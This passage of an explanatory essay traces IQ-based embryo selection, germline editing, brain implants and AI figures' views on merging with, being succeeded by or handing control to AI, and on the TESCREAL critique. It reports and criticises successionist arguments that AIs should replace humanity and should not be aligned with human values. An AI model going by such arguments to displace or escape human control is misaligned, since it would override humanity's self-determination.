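Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the 14.3-point figure is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Nucleus itself estimates an advantage of 7.2 points over an average embryo. The formula gives a similar gain, 7.1 points, based on Nucleus's report that its model explains about 19% of the variation. The worst embryo should be about as far below average as the best is above it, so a couple would gain 14 points only if they would otherwise have implanted the worst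 of the ten. To gain 14 points over an average embryo, they would need 20 embryos and a model that explained about 50% of the variation, well over twice the share Nucleus reports.

Even 7 points may be too high. The computational biologist Lior Pachter objected that the company calculated the gain as if people chose partners without regard to intelligence. Clever people tend to have children with each other, and parents who are genetically similar produce embryos that differ less than the formula predicts, which leaves less to choose from. In *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, Komando (2026) mentions an outside analysis that puts the advantage nearer 5 points.

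All these figures come from models and from people who were not selected as embryos. The oldest children born after polygenic screening are still in primary school, so no one can yet check the predictions against their adult abilities.

On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop advertisements suggesting it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use and that choosing embryos for height or intelligence was outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

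Neither body can forbid the service, and no federal law in the United States does. According to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), Nucleus argued at launch that its software is not a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve, because trait predictions are not medical diagnoses and the company does not tell parents which embryo to implant.

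Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious inherited conditions. A British couple might still have their embryos scored abroad. In *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, Ball (2026) doubts that the present rules would stop them from insisting on their choice of embryo.

### Editing embryos

Selection can only find the best of the embryos a couple has. Germline editing would change an embryo's DNA, and the child would pass the change on to any descendants. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies, twin girls. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to protect them. A court later sent him to prison for three years.

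In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that they had edited embryos using base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, and that it caused far less damage to the chromosomes than earlier editing did. Dieter Egli, who led the work, says the technique is not ready for reproductive use. The chief clinical officer of Nucleus, a company that ranks embryos, co-wrote the paper.

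A few startups are preparing for when embryo editing works. Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, have both backed one of them, Preventive. The company says it is studying whether editing can safely prevent serious disease. Even if it can, editing for intelligence would be hard, because each of the thousands of genetic variants involved has a tiny effect, and nobody can yet make thousands of safe edits in one embryo.

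The law is much stricter on editing embryos than on selecting them. Since December 2015, Congress has stopped the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which leaves no legal way to run a trial in the United States. Britain and dozens of other countries also ban starting a pregnancy this way. In many places, researchers are allowed to edit embryos that they will not implant.

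People in the AI industry fund much of this work. Besides Altman's investments, Founders Fund, the venture firm Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Nucleus and OpenAI. An investment is poor evidence of what someone thinks about people who decline enhancement, because an investor may simply expect a profit or want to prevent disease. But it does give the investor a financial interest in persuading parents to say yes.

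The views of Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who now works for Herasight, are a closer link to the older movement. He has called the moral foundations of *Buck v. Bell* defensible. In an interview transcribed on diyhpl.us, *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, he discusses why most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Herasight sells to couples who come to it, and nothing in its service resembles the Virginia law. But parents who want to know what people in this industry think of those deemed unfit can read the published view of at least one person in it.

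### Brain implants

Brain implants could in principle help people who are already alive, and adults can decide for themselves whether to get one. So far they have restored lost abilities and have not given anyone new ones.

Elon Musk and several scientists founded Neuralink in 2016, partly in the hope that people could keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it. In January 2024 surgeons implanted its device in Noland Arbaugh, a man paralysed below the shoulders, who could then move a cursor and play chess on a computer by thinking. Many of the implant's fine threads later slipped out of place, and engineers had to adjust the software to recover the lost performance. By early 2026 about 20 people had the device, all of them in trials for patients with severe disabilities.

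Implants can also decode attempted speech. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a man who had almost lost his speech to motor neurone disease could communicate about 32 words a minute through an implant, with about 97% accuracy. Healthy people speak roughly five times as fast. None of these devices would yet give a healthy person anything that a keyboard doesn't, and surgeons must open the skull to fit most of them.

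A faster connection between brain and computer might not help a healthy person much, because the limit may be in the brain itself. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing or solving puzzles.

Investors are betting otherwise. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to connect brains to computers without inserting electrodes into brain tissue. The company raised about $250 million in January 2026, with OpenAI as the largest backer. Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates have invested in Synchron, whose device reaches the brain through a vein.

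### Would cleverer people make AI safer?

Some supporters of enhancement hope it will help make AI safe, as well as produce healthy or successful children. They expect AI to become far more intelligent than people, and they doubt that today's researchers can make it safe. If more capable people would have a better chance, raising human intelligence is a way to protect everyone, including those who decline enhancement.

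In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom accepted that cleverer people would build powerful AI sooner. But he thought enhancement would probably help on balance, because making such an AI safe takes foresight, while researchers can make much of the progress in capability by trial and error.

Bostrom also described how reluctance would fade. Once a few countries had adopted embryo selection, others would fear falling behind them in science, business and war. Parents would see selected children fill the elite schools and want the same for their own. He presented this as a plausible forecast. It is also the race in which two families both pay for enhancement and neither gains an advantage over the other. He treated it mainly as a reason enhancement would spread, and said little about the families who would rather not join in.

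Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make a more drastic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want an international ban on building more capable AI because they expect a superhuman system to kill everyone. A ban would only buy time, so they suggest using that time to make some people much more intelligent. Those people might solve the problem, or at least recognize when they had not.

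Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the same institute, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to speed up work on methods such as embryo selection and editing, which he hopes will produce more people able to deal with AI. Under his principle of "genomic liberty", parents may choose their children's genes or leave them to chance, and the state should neither forbid the technology nor push anyone to use it. The essay *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* comes from the same project.

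These safeguards would have protected Carrie Buck's family, but they offer less protection against pressure from other parents. Bostrom forecasts that this pressure will come from thousands of families choosing freely, and genomic liberty protects their choices as firmly as it protects a refusal.

Still, this argument is better for people who decline than Persson and Savulescu's case for compulsory moral enhancement was, because it does not require everyone to take part. Solving a scientific problem takes some exceptionally able people, and it makes no difference how many others decline.

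Small average gains can matter here because they have a large effect at the extremes. In a population with an average IQ of 100, about 14 in 10,000 people score above 145. If selection raised the average to 107, about 56 in 10,000 would. Having four times as many people of that ability might well speed up research, if the gain is real and very large numbers of parents use the service.

Timing is a much bigger obstacle. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2014 that selected children would need decades to grow up and begin their careers, and AI has advanced very quickly since then. Prospective parents already reason this way about medicine. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, Metacelsus (2026) gives less weight to an embryo's risk of heart disease because a boy born in 2027 probably would not fall ill until about 2072, when treatment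 should be much better. By the same reasoning, there is a poor case for choosing an embryo today to help with a problem researchers may face within a few years.

There are two respectable replies. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI first, and if a halt lasted for decades, the children would have time to grow up. But that would depend on a treaty that would be harder to achieve than anything in genetics. Others regard enhancement as insurance in case AI progress slows down, which justifies some research but doesn't make embryo selection an answer to AI in the near future. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody knows how to do it.

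The children would also have to want to do this work. Parents can select an embryo hoping to raise a great scientist, but the child may prefer to become a pianist. Habermas worried about people growing up under someone else's plan for their lives, and a plan to save the world from AI would put unusual pressure on a child.

### What parents face if they decline

In the autumn of 2025, Nucleus covered parts of the New York subway with advertisements reading "Have your best baby" and "Have a smarter baby". In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) imagines the dread of a parent who sees the ads but already has a toddler and so has missed the chance. He argues that the service's existence alone makes deciding whether to use it part of responsible parenthood, even for parents who decline.

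Ball thinks the slogan implies that anyone who declines is careless about their child's future. Nucleus does not say so, and most advertisers imply that a good parent would buy their product, but choosing an embryo, unlike buying a pram, can't be undone. Ball also quotes a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* that calls the tests "a new source of stigma and pressure for parents", whether or not they work. A couple who turn down a useless test lose nothing by it, but relatives who believe the advertisements may still blame them.

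Sadeghi rejects the word "eugenics" because, he says, his company, Nucleus Genomics, only gives people information. In its launch announcement, the company quoted him comparing embryo screening to training, supplements and sleep, and saying that health "isn't just the absence of disease". Defenders can fairly add that many customers want to spare a child an illness they have seen in their own family. Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, talks about her mother, who went blind as an adult from a genetic condition. Metacelsus writes about his own family's well-being, not the population's. Such parents are not practising eugenics under Galton's definition.

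But information can change what other people expect of someone. A couple who knowingly implant an embryo with a higher predicted risk of schizophrenia will have to explain their choice, at least to each other, if the child becomes ill. Couples who want to avoid this have to decline before they see the scores.

Declining at that stage may become harder as the test becomes easier to get. Many IVF clinics already check embryos for missing or extra chromosomes. Herasight has developed a method that calculates IQ and disease scores from the data of that routine check, through a couple's local clinic, so patients who want the scores need no extra biopsy. Patients who don't want them would still have the necessary data on file, and a clinic could offer the scores as one more box on the form. That would be a small nudge compared with what the superintendent at Sonoma asked of his patients, and the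 fertility doctors' society currently advises clinics against offering the service.

The companies are also marketing "elective IVF" to people with no medical need for it, according to *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025). In February 2026, Nucleus introduced a cheek-swab test that models 100 potential children for a couple who have not yet conceived, as the company announced in *Nucleus Upgrades Preview, The First True Glimpse of Your Future Child* (2026). Products like these can make couples who conceive in the usual way look as if they have declined enhancement.

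The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 gives American parents some protection from health insurers, which may not require a genetic test or set premiums by the results. The act also covers embryos. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, so companies selling those policies have more freedom to ask about genetic risks, although some states have added their own limits.

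The public seems to favour selection more than the doctors do. In *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, Dolan (2026) reports a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When asked in general terms, people favoured screening for disease over screening for traits such as intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low intelligence almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

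These answers are about people's own choices, and someone can want a test without blaming a neighbour who turns it down. Ball and Fechtel make a good case that pressure is likely, but they argue from advertisements and from what parents are like. Better evidence would come from asking couples who declined screening how clinic staff, relatives and friends treated them afterwards, and asking them again if their child fell ill.

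Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has said people will be interested in a tool that gives them a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT" (quoted in Martschenko and Trejo, 2026). A gain of a few IQ points could triple the chance for some families' children, for the same reason that it multiplies the number of people with IQs above 145. But MIT would not admit three times as many students, so other people's children would lose places.

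Some of those children's parents could not have afforded IVF, and others would have had a smaller expected gain for the same money. In the preprint on Herasight's score, the score's correlation with ability was 64% as strong among African American children as among children of European ancestry, because most participants in the genetic studies behind it were of European descent. If the score weakens as much between siblings, a black couple with ten embryos could expect to gain about 4.7 points, compared with 7.3 for a white couple.

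## 2017 to 2026: What AI developers and futurists say about people who stay as they are

A couple who turn down an embryo test forgo a gain of a few IQ points at most for their child. Some AI developers and investors expect much larger changes within their own lifetimes. They describe three possible futures: people merge with machines, machines take over from people, or people stay as they are and use AI as a tool, with those who don't use it falling behind. Some predict these futures, some warn against them and some recommend them. Several also have commercial interests, unlike Bernal in 1929.

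### Merging with machines

Altman made the best-known case for merging in *The Merge*, a blog post from December 2017, two years after he co-founded OpenAI. He predicted that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. To avoid this, he said, humans and machines should form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, people might be only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system) and then fade away.

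Altman both predicted and recommended the merge. He did not mention people who would rather not take part, and they are a problem for his argument. If a tenth of humanity refused to merge, there would still be two groups with a claim to the same planet, which is the situation he wanted to avoid. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes what it calls "the assumption of scale" in such forecasts, the idea that any coming change must reach everybody.

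It is also unclear what refusing would involve. Altman counted becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as one way to merge, and he believed phones and social media had already started the process. By that standard, most people had begun to merge without anyone asking them. He wrote that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made "a real effort to combat it", so he knew from experience that holding back was possible but hard.

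Altman has since used milder language. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", in a post covered in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. On May 1, 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". That statement is closer to his 2017 post than The Nation (2026) suggests by contrasting them, because he opposed replacement in 2017 too, and a merge would augment people. He did not say in either text what would happen to someone who wanted no augmentation.

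By 2026 merging was also a business. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI announced its investment in the company, which Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity, and promised a "human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". The announcement is partly an advertisement, but it presents the technology as a product offered to people, who can decline it.

Elon Musk has described how an AI might see a person without an implant. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said Neuralink's long-term aim was to improve the "symbiosis" of humans and AI by speeding up communication between them. If an AI can communicate at terabits per second and a person at only a few bits per second, he said, then for the AI "it's like talking to a tree", and even a friendly AI would get bored.

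By Musk's own numbers, an implant would not solve this problem. He hoped Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in about five years, but an AI that communicated at a terabit per second would still be a million times faster. The implant would make far more difference between people. Musk said that users could communicate with other humans in new ways, but only if the others wanted a Neuralink too, because otherwise they could not "absorb the signals fast enough". Kurzweil had made much the same forecast about conversation in 2099. Musk treated having the implant as a choice and did not sound contemptuous of people who would choose otherwise, although he runs the company that makes it.

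Musk wanted to start with patients, because a new device carries risks that only a large benefit can justify. He would consider healthy users once thousands of people had used implants for years with minimal risk. But he planned to enhance the patients too, by letting a paralysed person communicate faster than a healthy one, because "while we're in there, why not?" This could be awkward for a patient who wants only the treatment, since the same operation would deliver both the treatment and the enhancement.

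Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and now leads AI work at Meta, told the podcaster Shawn Ryan in June 2025 that he was waiting to have children until brain implants worked. He reasoned that the brain is most adaptable in the first seven years or so, and that children who grew up with implants would use them in ways adults never could. He did not tell other parents to wait. An implant in infancy would be harder to justify than embryo selection in one respect, because the parents would be choosing surgery for a healthy child who already exists and cannot refuse.

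The investor Peter Thiel also belongs with this group, although critics usually quote him as an example of something worse. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked again whether it should survive, Thiel said "Yes". He said he wanted technology to let people transform their hearts, minds and bodies, but that he would rather keep his own body than upload his mind to a computer. His hesitation was strange, but he recommended transforming human beings and giving a wider choice to those who want it, without saying what he thought of those who don't.

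### Machines as successors

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them for good results. In a 2023 talk, he argued that "succession to AI is inevitable". He accepted that the machines might "displace us from existence", and said that "we should not resist" the succession. The critic Émile Torres, who quotes these words in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, is hostile to Sutton's view, but it is hard to read them more charitably. Like Moravec in the 1980s, Sutton both predicted the succession and recommended it.

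People who think like this are now called AI successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* defines them as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir". They argue that since AIs could become our moral superiors, it would be wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values. Nicholas Agar's worry about "post-persons" started from a similar idea, that some beings could rank morally above us, but he concluded that nobody should create them.

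Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has tried to turn the idea into a programme. In June 2025 he held a symposium, "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind", in a San Francisco mansion. Vox summarises a worthy successor as an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. An AI that fell short of this would have no claim to take over. Attendance was by invitation, so most of the people such an AI would replace had no part in discussing what would make it worthy.

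Guests at these events don't all agree with the host, so a guest list is poor evidence of who wants humanity to end. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told a later symposium in New York that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella told him he was brave to have come. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode called *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, and a civilization that uses AI to become wiser could still have people in it.

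The most famous argument about AI succeeding humanity took place at a party in California around 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, wrote in 2017 that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Musk has told much the same story, and has said that the argument was one reason he helped to found OpenAI. Page has said very little about it in public. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, by analogy with racism, to criticize people who disregard suffering merely because the sufferer is an animal. By using the word against Musk, Page was calling the wish for humanity to continue a prejudice.

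Musk later seemed to change sides. On October 5, 2026, he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". More than five million people saw the post, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) wrote more cautiously that Musk "seems to now have made peace with this possibility".

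Musk's one joking sentence about a bootloader doesn't show what he now believes will happen to people. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis's essay in Arena Magazine on an earlier Musk post with the same metaphor, explains that a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader, which stops being active once its work is done. Musk may have meant that humans would be extinct or retired, or only that they would have done something to be proud of. In 2024 he had suggested that people might remain useful to AI as "a source of will", but in the joke he didn't count their survival as part of the success.

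It is hard to tell how common successionism is. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, and that some of them consider having human babies unethical. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Torres thinks the view has become wildly popular in Silicon Valley. Ruxandra Teslo, who has heard people there defend it, thinks it is neither popular nor common. These are all personal impressions, and a decent survey would be better evidence than any of them.

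### Is replacing a species a kind of eugenics?

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, uses "digital eugenics" for a variant of transhumanism whose supporters want to do away with biology altogether. They could upload human minds to computers, making people digital beings, or build separate AIs to replace us. Torres notes that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain human groups to dominate the others, whereas supporters of digital eugenics want something new to dominate everyone.

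Torres also argues that nobody would survive being uploaded. A computer can copy a program, so there could be two copies of an uploaded mind. If each copy were you and one of them died, you would be alive and dead at the same time, which is impossible. The copies must therefore be somebody else. If Torres is right, a person who declines uploading has not missed anything. Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading after his death, but his decision puts no pressure on anyone else.

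The word "eugenics" fits uploading and AI successors badly. Even its broadest common definition concerns the genes of future people, and an AI has no genes or human parents. Eugenicists also ranked people and needed those at the top to have children, whereas successionists don't need anyone to have children and would have AI replace everyone, including both Carrie Buck and the judges who ruled against her.

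Torres has a point about the reasoning. Galton wrote that inferior races always disappear before superior ones, and this did not trouble him much. Sutton's advice not to resist rests on a similar belief, that more capable beings have a better claim to the future than those already here. The people Lanier describes, who think it wrong to have human babies, are even closer to Galton because they have a view about who should be born.

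But an idea can share a premise with eugenics without being eugenics. Calling succession eugenics also makes it sound like a new version of sterilization, when the possible harm is the death of everyone. "Replacement" is a plainer word and easier to argue about.

The term fits another group better. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to take over, as long as the posthumans are "extensions of us". If only some people were extended and the rest died out, the living would again be divided into those with a future and those without. That would be much closer to Galton's caste or Bernal's human zoo, even if the enhanced no longer used genes.

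### Staying human at a disadvantage

On Meta's earnings call of July 30, 2025, an investment analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg whether glasses would eventually replace smartphones. Zuckerberg said that he wore contact lenses and would be at a cognitive disadvantage without them. He thought that in the future a person without AI glasses "or some way to interact with AI" would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with the people they were working with "or competing against" (Meta, 2025).

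Zuckerberg's claim is weaker than it first sounds, because a phone with a chatbot would presumably count as the other way to interact with AI that he allowed for. He also hedged it with "I think" and "probably". But the prediction was also a sales pitch, since he was telling investors why they should expect people to buy his company's glasses.

Contact lenses correct a defect, so Zuckerberg's comparison implies that an ordinary healthy mind has become something to correct, and a person who declines AI glasses looks like someone refusing treatment. Allen Buchanan predicted this kind of change in 1996, when he argued that a society partly chooses who will be disabled in it. Zuckerberg did not wish anyone to be worse off. But part of the disadvantage he described exists only because other people use AI, and he profits when more of them do.

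By 2025 some people in San Francisco were saying, half-jokingly, that they had only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". The idea is that workers can bargain today because employers need them. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, people would have to live on what they owned or what governments chose to give them, and anyone without savings would have no way to catch up. The phrase can be a warning or advice to make money quickly, but that advice is of no use to most people.

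In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI will overtake people with less intellectual ability first, and that they could form an unemployed or very badly paid underclass. He argues that if AIs were thousands of times more productive than humans, the trouble of trading with a human at all might outweigh the gain, though economists would normally say that even a worse worker has something to trade. He also fears for democracy, which he thinks depends on the economy needing the population as a whole.

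Eugenicists were preoccupied with much the same group, but Amodei responds very differently. He recommends progressive taxation and large-scale giving by the rich, and says he and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. More optimistic people reply that an economy run by AI would be so rich that even a tiny share of it would keep everyone comfortable. That may be true, but most people would then depend on somebody else's decision to share.

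In this forecast, people fall into the underclass because they lack property, whether or not they have declined enhancement. Someone who uses AI all day but owns no property could end up there, while a landowner who never uses a computer might do very well. If the forecast is right, Zuckerberg's glasses would help workers only as long as employers still wanted humans to do the work.

The four questions from the start of this history give quite different answers for the strongest example of each future:

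| | Altman on merging, 2017 | Sutton on succession, 2023 | Zuckerberg on AI glasses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Nobody in particular, though he calls for worldwide coordination | In practice, the people who build AI | Each customer, with an eye on colleagues and rivals |
| By what means? | Implants, or close attachment to AI | Building more capable AI and not resisting it | Selling a product |
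| What counts as better? | Greater intelligence without a conflict between species | More capable minds, whether or not they are human | Performing well against other people |
| What standing do people outside have? | He does not mention them | Everyone is outside, and may cease to exist | The same rights as before, with a handicap |

### Who speaks up for refusing?

In 1998 the transhumanists promised to respect people who chose to remain unenhanced. AI developers have said little as direct, but some have warned against altering people carelessly. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei considers what very fast progress in biology might bring, including the power to raise human intelligence or "radically modify human biology". He hopes for good results if people do this responsibly. He also warns that attempts to make people smarter might make them unstable or hungry for power, and says uploading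 carries risks he finds "disquieting".

Amodei warns about enhancement going wrong but doesn't discuss people who would refuse it even if it worked. He is more helpful to them a little later, when he writes that people can have a purpose without being the best at anything, and that society must separate self-worth from the economic value people produce. A person who believed that could live among more capable minds without feeling like a failure, though the belief would not help them find work.

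Altman wrote in September 2025 that access to AI might one day count as a fundamental human right. Such a right would help people who can't afford AI, but people who want to live without it need other protections, such as a guarantee that schools, banks and employers will still deal with them.

Late in 2026 the argument shifted from changing people's bodies to who holds power. Teslo describes a view called "handoverism", in which people survive, unaltered and comfortable, while an AI directs the future of their civilization. She quotes an employee of a large AI company who said this was not his preferred outcome but he could see no other. Others recommend a handover. In June 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued that we should aim for "a kind of handoff" of high-stakes decisions, provided it is to the right kind of AI. Teslo asks what role the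 consent of most of humanity plays.

Nobody can individually decline a handover to AI as they could an implant, because an AI that governs a country also governs the people who voted against it. People could refuse only together, for instance by banning the technology, and some of those who worry most about AI dislike that idea. The writer Scott Alexander favours giving scientists more time to make superintelligence safe, but he has written that a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The childhood metaphor makes refusal sound like a failure to grow up, much as Huxley compared resistance to eugenics with older prejudices. Torres replies that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want such a future. Torres cites no count for this, but supporters of that future have not shown that most people agree with them either.

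*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, 2026, described a debate over whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure. He added that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

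Wang also warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman against a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Wang had earlier spoken of implants for children, and Altman of a merge that probably could not be stopped. Wanting people to change is consistent with wanting them to stay in charge. Both men compete with Anthropic and had a commercial reason to criticize it.

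Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued on December 5 that it was reasonable to infer Amodei's support for handover from his own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of people working on AI safety support handover, but this was a guess she published after living in San Francisco for only three weeks. Amodei's disavowal is at least clear enough to hold him to. It may be harder to reconcile with his January essay, where he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". By November he was saying that AI's ability to improve itself might need limits.

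## 2023 to 2026: Does this history tell us what AI developers value?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres judge AI developers mainly by where their ideas came from. In April 2024, they argued in the journal *First Monday* that the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in British and American eugenics. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Gebru had worked in the AI industry, and Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

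They coined the acronym TESCREAL partly to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres explains that they kept having to list the many affiliations of people such as Bostrom. The letters stand for seven outlooks:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, Max More's libertarian version of it
- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will soon transform the world
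- cosmism, the hope of spreading through space and re-engineering the universe
- rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the website LessWrong
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future

### The argument and its evidence

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The argument runs roughly like this:

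1. Eugenics came in two waves. The first, from Galton to the 1970s, tried to change populations over many generations by influencing who had children. The second, from the 1990s, hoped to improve people within a single generation, using genetic engineering and other technologies.
2. First-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, which became part of the second wave. The other six outlooks have close ties to it.
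3. People in these communities share many of the old eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, especially about intelligence.
4. Their ideas and money drive the race to build AGI.
5. The race is already doing harm, mostly to people who were badly off before it began.

Histories of eugenics support the distinction between the waves. Historians and philosophers disagree about whether voluntary enhancement counts as eugenics, so Torres was wrong to tell the Truthdig audience that transhumanism is "uncontroversially considered to be a version of eugenics".

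Julian Huxley is the main evidence for a link between transhumanism and eugenics. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* is a popular guide to the paper, and according to the notes behind it, Huxley developed transhumanism while president of the British Eugenics Society. This dates his transhumanism several years too late, but he was a eugenicist throughout, so the mistake hardly weakens the link.

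Gebru and Torres cite overlapping membership as evidence of ties among the seven outlooks. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The overlap is real, but Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that people in the later part of the acronym don't have to be transhumanists. If transhumanism is what connects the bundle to eugenics, the connection is weaker for an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and has no interest in becoming posthuman.

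The evidence of discriminatory attitudes consists of individual incidents. The notes published by Globaia list messages from 1996 in which prominent Extropians ranked races by intelligence. One member worried that the press would call transhumanists "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". Gebru and Torres also cite effective altruists and longtermists who wrote approvingly of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*.

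A more recent example is PELTIV, a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested to estimate how valuable particular people might be to its long-term aims. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, candidates earned points only for an IQ above 120 and lost points for an average IQ of 100. People working on AI scored highest, and people working on poverty or climate change scored low. Although any employer ranks applicants, and PELTIV had nothing to do with who should have children, an organisation that sets out to help everyone had tried scoring people by IQ.

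Torres described an early article in the project as a catalogue of "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". Such a catalogue can prove that these attitudes exist and that prominent people held them, but not how common they are, because nobody counted the members who never wrote anything of the kind.

### Ideas, money and the AGI race

Gebru's best evidence that these ideas influenced AI development is about the field's beginnings. Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", co-edited an early book on the subject and wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Elon Musk and Peter Thiel were early investors in DeepMind. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, granted $30 million to OpenAI. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then the most famous effective altruist donor, put about $500 million into Anthropic through his companies.

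Later investors were mostly ordinary businesses. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023, more than 400 times the Open Philanthropy grant. After Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed, their administrators sold the Anthropic shares. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

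In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want to make money, but calls the bundle "no less integral" to the race. Funding records can't establish that the bundle matters as much as profit. They also fit a simpler explanation, that people with unusual beliefs about the future started or backed some of these companies when few others would, and the prospect of profit then made the companies enormous. The early money may have mattered more than its size suggests, because the grant to OpenAI came with a seat on its board.

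The harms are well documented. Kenyan workers who filtered violent and abusive text for ChatGPT described lasting damage to their mental health and families. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because no list of tests can cover everything. AI has become far more capable since they wrote that attempts at AGI had been largely unsuccessful, but this makes the testing problem more serious. Neither problem depends on the history, since both would be just as serious if the companies involved had never heard of transhumanism.

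*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to AI safety and contends that utopian promises to free all of humanity exclude black people and other marginalized groups. The paper and the five steps contain little about people who decline enhancement, though Torres thinks liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice.

### One creed or a shared conversation?

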